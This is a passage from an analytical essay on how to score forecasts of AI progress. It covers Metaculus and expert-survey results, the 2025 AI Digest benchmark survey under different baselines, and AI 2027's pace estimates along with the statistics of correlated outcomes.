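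Metaculus adds that even a perfectly calibrated crowd might have scored badly. When it simulated the 64 questions with the Community Prediction as the true probabilities, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The forecasts could therefore have been well calibrated, but someone who always gives the base rate is also well calibrated and has an S of 0. The simulation also treated the questions as independent, an assumption Dillon warned about in his own test. The community had expected about 17 of his 41 developments to happen, and he calculated only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer if they were independent. He thought this was weak evidence of over-optimism, because faster or slower progress in AI would affect many questions at once.

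For questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Forecasters on these questions give a probability distribution over possible answers, which implies a probability for each of many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the result will be below 10 or below 20. The CRPS is the average Brier score over all possible cut-off points, with the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

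The community's error of 0.096 is 44% below the baseline's 0.172. We can't convert that 44% into an S against the mean, because the baseline is a forecast that every value in the range is equally likely. The result may therefore not be as much better than the yes-or-no result as it looks. The baseline would score about 0.17 if the outcomes were spread evenly over their ranges, and no single forecast used for every question could then do better. It would also score about 0.17 if every outcome fell about a fifth of the way up its range, but always predicting that point would then have given an error of zero.

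Data on long-range questions is also very limited. A forum commenter counted how many resolved yes-or-no questions had a forecast at different times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions | Community's Brier score, AI | Metaculus Prediction's Brier score, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
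| 6 months | 777 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The Metaculus Prediction may seem more accurate further in advance because the rows cover different questions. Each row leaves out the questions that weren't open long enough, and the commenter noted that questions with longer lives tend to resolve yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. With 13 questions, a yes on one forecast at 10% raises the score by 0.06 compared with a no. The last row has only one question, which is too few to judge whether Metaculus is good at forecasting AI three years ahead.

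*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covered 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, had commissioned in 2019. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely. Their average score was much lower than the average for numerical questions on Metaculus generally, even though the tournament offered cash prizes. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts had no clear bias overall. Most of Metaculus's more recent analyses, such as those in *AI forecasting in 2026*, score AI systems as forecasters rather than scoring forecasts about AI.

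### What has happened since

All of these scores are dated, since most of the questions came due before GPT-4 or very soon after it. Some milestones that seemed far away then no longer do. The 2016 experts gave a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents have settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. The Olympiad is a different competition from the Putnam, and people disagree about whether the agents could write a publishable paper on their own, so whether either milestone has been met could be disputed too.

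In Levermore's table, these two forecasts were among the experts' best, with squared errors of only 0.01, because AI hadn't met either milestone by 2023. If we accept that AI met the theorem milestone in 2026, the median date was 40 years too late. That error would add 1,600 to the total squared error if forecasts were scored in years, but at most 1 if they were scored as probabilities. Scoring probabilities at a fixed date avoids the bias towards early dates, but it doesn't measure how far wrong a date was.

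Waiting another five years will help less than Levermore expected. He hoped it would provide about twice as much data, but ten years after the survey, his method gives a probability of exactly 50% for 19 of the 32 milestones. Each of these adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the milestone was reached, so only the other 13 could show whether the experts did better or worse than always saying 50%. More precise probabilities wouldn't help much, because the median date for 15 of the 19 was exactly ten years away.

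The survey's most famous forecast still can't be scored. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. If 2042 is right, the 2016 forecast was 19 years too late, but the later experts could also be wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in the 18 months after they made their forecasts. Many of those forecasts gave numbers that can be compared directly with the results.

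## Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025, scored against the mean

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran a survey that asked for numbers of this kind, and 421 people took part. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions. Five were about the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The others were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology.

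Most respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organization that later compared the forecasts with the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected this much later.

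OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's reported scores on two of the benchmarks were far above earlier ones, so the table gives starting values from before and after the announcement.

| Question | Start, before o3 | Start, after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
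| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
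| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Each forecast is the median of the respondents' medians, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, the research group where Dean and Lifland work. Lifland decided how the questions resolved.

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but expected far too little revenue and too much public concern. It thinks they missed on Cybench partly because many didn't extrapolate the trend and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The survey had also given them an outdated starting score. Binksmith and colleagues learned later that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an older OpenAI model, o1.

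S is undefined for the questions about OpenAI's danger ratings. One question had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, and the other three all resolved yes, so the base rate is 100% and the baseline has no error. The median probabilities for the three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. This score depends on a judgment to count the question with the 30% forecast as resolved. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed its definitions.

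Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 ranges did. But these ranges were scored against only five results, so the close match to 80% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it would be with 684 separate results. If the best Cybench score had been 95%, for example, many of the 130 Cybench ranges would have missed it together. A larger survey would make the median more precise but would not add outcomes to score it against.

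### The score for four benchmarks

Four of the results are percentages of tasks solved, so we can score them together. Epoch AI did not compare the forecasts with the mean, and we calculated all the skill scores below from the published figures. The four results average 69.05%, which is the baseline's forecast for each.

| Benchmark | Forecast minus result | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of the baseline |
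|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 | 50.4 | 140.4 |
| Cybench | −20.0 | 400.0 | 167.7 |
| OSWorld | −12.6 | 158.8 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 | 0.5 | 803.7 |
| Average | −6.55 | 152.4 | 281.1 |

S is 1 − 152.4/281.1, or 0.46. The forecasts' RMS error is 12.3 points and the baseline's is 16.8, a reduction of 26%. The correlation is 0.81, and Murphy's formula splits the score as follows:

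S = 0.654 − 0.043 − 0.153 = 0.458

The formula starts with an r² of 0.654 and subtracts 0.043 for spread (k is 1.02) and 0.153 for bias (the forecasts averaged 6.55 points too low).

An S of 0.46 is nearly three times the betting markets' score in football. But the football score is based on thousands of games, and this one changes completely if we remove a single benchmark.

### How much depends on FrontierMath

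FrontierMath's result was 28 points below the average, so it accounts for 71% of the baseline's total squared error. Its forecast was also the most accurate. The table shows S and r when we leave out each benchmark in turn and recalculate the mean.

| Left out | Forecasts' RMS error | Baseline's RMS error | S | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 16.8 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.7 | 17.7 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
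| Cybench | 8.4 | 17.3 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| OSWorld | 12.3 | 19.2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath | 14.3 | 4.2 | −10.5 | 0.46 |

Removing FrontierMath raises the forecasts' RMS error by only 2 points, but the score falls from 0.46 to −10.5. The drop is large because the other three results all lie between 72.6% and 82%, and guessing their average for each one would produce only small errors. Neither score describes the forecasters fairly. Three results this similar can't show whether anyone knew which would be highest.

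Before o3, a low score on FrontierMath was an easy guess, because the best score was 2% and the next lowest benchmark was at 24.5%. After o3, FrontierMath and OSWorld were almost level. Respondents who answered then had to judge that AI would improve much faster at using a computer than at hard mathematics, and most of them seem to have got this right.

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by coincidence. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two and missed by 0.7 points. If we keep the other three forecasts and use the earlier group's median for FrontierMath, S is about −0.34. With the later group's median, it is about 0.37.

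Hydrologists have the same problem with much longer records. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, studied the sampling uncertainty of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is the same as S, across many river basins. They found that a few data points can dominate the score, partly because squaring gives large misses so much weight. Since this can happen even with thousands of days of data, it isn't surprising that the score for a set of four benchmarks depends on one of them.

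Clark and colleagues found similar trouble with a popular alternative, the Kling-Gupta efficiency. As *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) sets out, this measure has separate terms for the correlation, the ratio of the two standard deviations and the ratio of the two means. Its usual form is 1 minus the square root of the sum of three squares:

KGE = 1 − √[(1 − r)² + (1 − k)² + (1 − f̄/ȳ)²]

For the four benchmarks it is 0.79, and without FrontierMath it is −1.11. Switching to another formula therefore doesn't solve the problem.

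### Small changes to the results

Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which lowers S from 0.56 to 0.46. OSWorld is poorly suited to forecasts made a year ahead because its maintainers keep changing it. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

The Cybench result depends on very few tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. If it had solved one more, the result would have been 84.6% and S would have been 0.40.

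These changes are smaller than the effect of leaving out FrontierMath, but they are still large. Correcting one result produces a gap of 0.10, which would look like a real difference in skill if it separated two forecasters.

### The sampling error of r

We can put rough limits on the correlation with a standard approximation. It converts r into a quantity z that behaves more like a bell curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

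The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 1 for four outcomes. An r of 0.81 gives a z of 1.12, so the approximate 95% interval for z runs from −0.84 to 3.08. This corresponds to an interval for r of −0.68 to 0.996. The data are therefore compatible with anything from forecasters who tend to order the benchmarks backwards to forecasters who order them almost perfectly.

The approximation is crude for so few outcomes, and it assumes that they are independent and come from a bell-shaped distribution. We can check it without assuming a bell shape by reassigning the forecasts to the benchmarks at random, as in the shuffles of the 2016 survey. Four forecasts allow only 24 assignments. Three of these, including the actual one, give a correlation of at least 0.81, so a random assignment would do this well one time in eight. Even the best assignment would come up by chance 4% of the time.

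With these forecasts and results, S is positive for all six assignments that give FrontierMath the lowest forecast and negative for the other 18.

Metaculus had the same questions, with only three to five forecasters on each. At one point their forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench, 52.3% for OSWorld and 14% for FrontierMath. The FrontierMath forecast is below the score OpenAI announced for o3, so it probably dates from before the announcement. The Metaculus forecasts have a correlation of 0.96 with the results, higher than the survey's, but an S of −0.36, lower than the survey's. They were almost 18 points too low on average, and this bias alone lowers their S by 1.10. Four outcomes are too few to tell which group knew more about AI.

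### No change as the baseline

The hindsight mean is an odd reference for benchmarks because their scores nearly always rise. In December 2024, the simplest forecast for someone with no view on AI was that each score would stay the same.

Against this no-change forecast, S is 0.91 with the starting scores from before o3 and 0.88 with those from afterwards. The survey forecasts are the same as before, but this baseline is very easy to beat, with an RMS error of 41 points using the earlier starting scores and 35 points using the later ones.

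A forecaster needs almost no knowledge to score well against such a baseline. Suppose someone had expected all four scores to rise by 20 points from their values before o3. This forecast doesn't indicate which benchmarks would improve most, and it predicts only about half the true average gain, but its S against no change is 0.72.

A mean calculated in advance does no better. The average starting score before o3 was 29%. Forecasting 29% for every benchmark gives an RMS error of 43 points, so the survey's S against it is 0.92. Any naive forecast fixed at the starting level will look poor after a year in which every score rose. Meteorologists prefer to use the more accurate of the naive methods, which here would again be the mean of the results, but that mean already includes the year's progress.

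### Gains in place of levels

We can avoid rewarding forecasters for knowing the starting scores by subtracting those scores from both the forecasts and the outcomes. We then compare the forecast gain on each benchmark with the actual gain, using the average actual gain as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain, before o3 | Actual gain, before o3 | Forecast gain, after o3 | Actual gain, after o3 |
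|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | 27.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 38.0 | 38.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| S | −0.93 | | 0.50 | |
| r | −0.19 | | 0.92 | |

Subtracting the same starting score from a forecast and its result leaves the error unchanged, so the forecasts' RMS error is 12.3 points in both cases. The baseline's error is 8.9 points before o3 and 17.5 points after.

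Before o3, the gains were fairly similar. FrontierMath ended far below the other benchmarks, but it also started far below them, so it no longer stands out when gains are compared. The forecasters now have to predict which benchmarks would gain more than others, and they got the order slightly backwards. They expected the smallest gain on Cybench, which had one of the largest.

Measuring gains from o3's scores changes the result from −0.93 to 0.50. When o3 was announced, its scores already accounted for 17 points of the gain on SWE-bench and 22 points of the gain on FrontierMath, so both benchmarks had much less left to gain than Cybench and OSWorld did. The new starting scores lower the forecast gains on SWE-bench and FrontierMath by the same amounts. The forecast and actual gains now share a pattern that comes largely from o3, and their correlation (r) rises from −0.19 to 0.92.

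Neither set of starting scores is right for everyone because, according to AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts before o3 and 275 made them afterwards. The organizers also rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for SWE-bench, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. They put the score at the end of December at 62%. If the starting scores are 62% for SWE-bench, 45% for Cybench and o3's score for FrontierMath, S on gains is 0.10.

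| Comparison | Start before o3 | Start after o3 | Start with 62% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels against the mean result | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Levels against no change | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gains against the mean gain | −0.93 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

All nine scores describe the same four forecasts and the same four results. The second row is the most relevant to whether the forecasters foresaw rapid progress. It shows that they did, although nearly any forecast of a large rise would have scored well. The third row comes closest to testing whether they knew which abilities would improve fastest, but the answer depends on how we treat an announcement made midway through the survey.

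### What a trend baseline would need

A better naive forecast would extend each benchmark's past trend, so forecasters would get credit only for knowing more than the recent rate of progress. S would also be the same for levels and gains, because this baseline has its own forecast for each benchmark, and subtracting the starting score would change neither its errors nor the forecaster's.

Extending the trend is difficult because we have to choose its shape. OSWorld's best score was 12.24% when its creators published it in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. If we treat these scores as eight months apart, we can extend the trend by twelve months in several ways. A straight line adds the same number of points each month. Exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor each month. With a straight line in log odds, where the odds are the tasks solved divided by the tasks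 failed, the score rises quickly in the middle of the range and flattens near 100%.

| Trend | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error | Survey's S on OSWorld alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43% | −30 | 0.82 |
| Straight line in log odds | 54% | −19 | 0.56 |
| Exponential growth | 69% | −3 | −14 |

The survey's median of 60% was more accurate than two of these trends and much less accurate than the third, exponential growth. Exponential growth happened to work here, but it can't continue as scores approach the maximum of 100%. Choosing it now because it came closest would be another use of hindsight.

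FrontierMath is harder still. It was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score on it from 2% to 24%, and a straight line through those two scores would have passed 100% well before the end of 2025. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, on which o3 had scored no more than 18.7%.

A fair trend baseline would need several comparable scores for each benchmark from before the forecasts. Someone would also have to decide in advance which scores count, when the trend starts, and what shape it takes. Forecasters who answered after o3 would need a different baseline from those who answered before it.

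Cotra's method can forecast benchmarks whose own records are short. In January 2026 she projected that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. She then estimated the score on each benchmark that usually goes with an index of 169. For FrontierMath's original three tiers of difficulty this was about 85%, which she reduced to 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a scale. This kind of baseline can cover a new benchmark as soon as a few models have scores on it. However, it assumes that the index will keep rising at a steady rate, and an error in that rate would bias every forecast in the same direction.

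### Why the other questions don't fit in

Adding RE-Bench, revenue and public concern would raise the number of outcomes from four to seven. Pooling the numbers in the first table gives an S of 0.89, but this is mostly false skill from mixing different groups, since anyone can tell that a benchmark result will be a larger number than the percentage of Americans worried about technology.

The pooled score also depends on the units. The revenue forecast was too low by 14.4 when measured in billions of dollars, but by 14,400 when measured in millions. In millions, this one question dominates the score, and S falls to 0.74 even though the forecasts are the same.

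RE-Bench seems easier to include because it also measures performance on tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. We could call the result of 1.13 "113%" and add it to the other four benchmarks, which gives an S of 0.77. But the other benchmarks have a maximum of 100%, while Epoch AI estimates an average maximum of 1.82 for RE-Bench. If we divide by that maximum, the forecast becomes 60%, the result becomes 62%, and S is 0.47. Both conversions are defensible, and the forecast was very accurate in either case. The first makes RE-Bench the highest result of the five, far above the mean, so an accurate forecast there gets much more credit. The result is also less reliable than it looks because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

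Logarithms turn errors into ratios, but they still depend on the units. The logarithm of $30.4 billion changes if we count in millions instead of billions, and this changes how far the result lies from the mean. To remove the units, we have to compare growth, using the logarithm of the ratio of each value to its starting value. For all seven questions, S is then 0.66 with the starting scores from before o3 and 0.06 with those from afterwards.

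Scoring growth in this way assumes that equal ratios are equally important. The forecast for public concern was 3.2 times the result, so it accounts for 72% of the total squared error, even though 2% and 0.625% are both tiny shares of the public. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast and accounts for most of the rest. For benchmarks, the assumption is plausible at low scores but not at high ones. Todd thinks his forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score of 80% can't double, so at high scores it may make more sense to measure how quickly the share of failures is shrinking.

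Growth also makes the starting value matter more. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Using this estimate with o3's scores lowers S from 0.06 to −0.34.

Another option is to divide each error by the typical size of a year's change on that question. This treats a normal year's progress on Cybench as equivalent to a normal year's growth in revenue. It would be reasonable with ten years of data on each, but most of these benchmarks had existed for less than a year when the survey opened, so the typical change would be a guess. Dividing by the changes in 2025 instead would use the results to decide how much each error counts.

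For now, it is best to report the seven errors separately. Even without a shared scale, the first table shows that the forecasters were close on three benchmarks, less close on two, and far off on revenue.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. It can't be scored yet because its questions are about December 31, 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market that copies one of the survey's questions, also allows a switch to a revised version of the benchmark if the difficulty is comparable.

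The new survey mixes units too. One question, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, asks how many months it takes for the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double. Faster progress lowers this number but raises the FrontierMath score. Forecasters who expected too little progress on both would therefore be too high on doubling time and too low on FrontierMath, and their errors would partly cancel in the average unless one of the scales were reversed.

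Early evidence suggests that progress has been faster than individual forecasters expected. Todd reports a FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026, well above Cotra's forecast of 80% for the end of the year. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra writes that her forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too low by early March. Her own predictions don't show how accurate the survey's median will be.

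Even a complete set of results will add only a little precision. If the 2026 survey supplied four more benchmarks measured in percent, and the correlation across all eight stayed at 0.81, the approximate 95% interval for r would run from 0.24 to 0.96. That would be good evidence that the forecasters knew something about which scores would be high, but the best possible S could still be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.93. The calculation also assumes that the eight results are independent.

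## AI outcomes that share a cause: the forecasts of AI 2027

AI results may rise or fall together, because a better training method or a shortage of chips can affect many of them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, in which AI takes over coding and becomes far better than people at nearly everything within a year. They have since treated progress as a single process that can run faster or slower than the story. In February 2026 they put its speed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

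### From 15 predictions to one pace

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo used results up to the end of 2025 to turn each numerical prediction into a ratio of actual to predicted pace. A ratio of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

| Quantity | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
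| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | | mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up research on AI software ("uplift") | | behind pace |

AI 2027 predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points. Measured in points gained, the ratio of actual to predicted pace is 0.19.

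They also graded the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which the research group METR measures. The length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the authors' published curve, which contained an error.

The 15 ratios have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%.

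At that pace, the scenario's rapid final year would start later and take longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A pace somewhat below 100% would not have surprised Kokotajlo and colleagues. They later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

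### What changed in 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Its main figure was 75%, which would mean that AI could replace a company's human programmers by mid-2027.

Part of the rise may have come from changes to the list. The AI Futures Project dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and for late-2025 computing power. It also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. The largest miss was now public concern about AI, which had not risen in the chosen survey.

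The next revision followed a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

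Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The study also covers only one company. The earlier uplift grades came from the authors' own estimates, so some of the change since February reflects a new way of measuring rather than faster progress.

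### A pace is not a skill score

A pace shows whether progress was faster or slower than predicted. S doesn't show this, because squaring removes the direction of an error. But a pace has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether 65% is good.

We can compare it with the no-change forecast. Suppose every prediction had the same pace p, measured as the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. The forecaster's error is then (1/p − 1) times the actual gain, while the no-change forecast misses by the whole gain. So

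S against no change = 1 − (1/p − 1)²

| Pace | S against no change |
|---|---|
| 40% | −1.25 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 65% | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 200% | 0.75 |

If progress runs at 50% of the predicted pace, the predicted gain is twice the actual gain, and the forecast is no more accurate than predicting no change. At 65%, the scenario would be much more accurate than predicting no change, although the last year of benchmark results showed that this baseline is easy to beat.

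The table doesn't apply directly to AI 2027, because its ratios differed across quantities, so errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Suppose two quantities gained the same amount, one at half the predicted pace and the other at one and a half times it. The average pace is 100%, as it would be for a perfect forecast, but S against no change is only 0.44.

Scoring the scenario against the mean would require converting dollars, percentages and task lengths to a common unit, and the result would depend on the unit chosen, as with the 2025 survey.

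### What a common shock does to the score

Even with a common unit, the hindsight mean is an unfair baseline when outcomes share a cause. To see how unfair, write each outcome as

y = μ + G + e

Here μ is a constant, G is the shock common to all outcomes, and e is each outcome's own noise. The shock and the noise terms are independent and average zero. If each outcome has variance V and any two have correlation c, the shock has variance cV and the noise has variance (1 − c)V.

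The hindsight mean is μ + G + ē, where ē is the average of the noise terms. Subtracting it from an outcome removes the shock:

y − ȳ = e − ē

Only the noise is left. Since the noise terms are independent, we can use the earlier result for independent outcomes, with (1 − c)V in place of V:

expected MSE of the hindsight mean = V(1 − c)(n − 1)/n

Someone who knows μ and always forecasts it has an expected MSE of V, because the shock is part of the error. With five outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, the hindsight mean's expected MSE is 0.4V. Forecasting μ, the best constant known in advance, therefore produces 2.5 times as much error, which corresponds to an S of about −1.5. With independent outcomes, S would be −0.25, so it is negative in both cases even though the forecaster made no mistake.

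| Outcomes scored (n) | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.67 | −1.50 | −5.25 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −4.56 |
| 50 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −1.04 | −4.10 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

These figures compare expected MSEs, as in the section on stock returns. The penalty disappears as the number of independent outcomes grows, but with a common shock, S approaches −c/(1 − c), so asking more questions about the same year removes little of the penalty.

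In a single year, S depends heavily on the size of the shock. With five outcomes and c = 0.5, the same constant forecast would have an S of −0.25 in a year without a shock, −1.5 after a shock of one standard deviation and −5.25 after a shock of two standard deviations.

Forecasters who know much more than μ can still have a negative score. The table compares three such forecasters, again with five outcomes and c = 0.5.

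| What the forecaster knows | MSE | S against the hindsight mean | S against μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only μ | V | −1.50 | 0 |
| μ and the noise in every outcome, but not the shock | 0.5V | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| μ and the shock, but none of the noise | 0.5V | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The second forecaster knows exactly how far each outcome will be above or below the others. The third knows exactly how fast AI will progress overall, which is what most people want to know. Both would have an S of 0.50 against an advance mean equal to μ, but both do worse than the hindsight mean. An advance mean is hard to set for AI because past averages come from periods of slower progress, so nobody has a reliable μ.

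### Fifty outcomes that count as two

For a forecaster who always says μ, the average error is the shock plus the average noise, apart from its sign. Its variance is

cV + (1 − c)V/n = V[1 + (n − 1)c]/n

With m independent outcomes it would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of outcomes:

**m = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]**

| Correlation c | 5 outcomes | 15 outcomes | 50 outcomes | No limit |
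|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 50 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of outcomes cannot exceed 1/c. At a correlation of 0.5, five outcomes count as 1.7 and fifty count as 1.96, so 45 more questions add less than a third of an outcome. AI 2027's 15 predictions would count as 1.9. Asking five questions in each of ten years would be far better than asking fifty in one year. If each year had its own independent shock, the fifty outcomes would count as about 17.

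The same formula applies to forecasting methods that agree with one another. In August, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. They extrapolated coding uplift, revenue, and the length of coding tasks, respectively. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results, although Lifland and colleagues acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

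But the three methods were not independent. The same people chose the inputs, and all three methods used the same model of how computing power and software improve. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three would provide only as much information as about 1.15 independent methods. The METR study to which the forecasters' model had given such a low probability came out less than three months later.

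### Ordering and overall pace

The effective number applies to the average error, and therefore to any judgment about overall pace. It does not apply to comparisons between outcomes, because subtracting one outcome from another cancels G and leaves only their own noise. Five correlated outcomes still give four independent comparisons with their average.

As in the five-number example, a shock that moves every outcome equally changes the bias but not r or k, because each outcome stays the same distance from the average. So in a year when everything went faster than expected, a forecaster can have an excellent r but a poor S.

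It makes sense to judge a forecaster's ordering of the quantities separately from the overall speed they predicted. The correlation, or a comparison of ranks, shows whether the forecaster knew which quantities would be high and which low. The average error shows whether the forecaster was right about overall speed, but when the shared shock is large, one year provides little more than one piece of evidence about that. AI 2027's pace figure measures overall speed and doesn't show whether the ordering was right.

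Benchmarks with a maximum score complicate this, because a shock can't move every score by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster would have been exactly right without a shock, but a breakthrough triples the odds that AI will solve each task.

| Forecast | Result after the shock | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

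The order stays the same, but the results are now closer together, so r falls slightly, from 1 to 0.98, and k rises from 1 to 1.34. S is 0.29, after penalties of 0.54 for bias and 0.13 for forecasts that vary too much. The same shock caused both penalties, though the second looks like a separate fault. If we scored gains instead of levels, the shock could change the order, because it adds most to benchmarks near the middle of the scale.

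Converting scores to log odds solves this in the example, because tripling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds. For real benchmarks, we also need to know the true maximum. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the practical limit of SWE-bench Verified at around 90%, and the models Epoch had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The best score for 2025, 80.9%, is 19 points below 100% but only 9 points below 90%, so its odds are 4.2 if the maximum is 100% and 8.9 if it is 90%.

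### How strongly do forecast errors move together?

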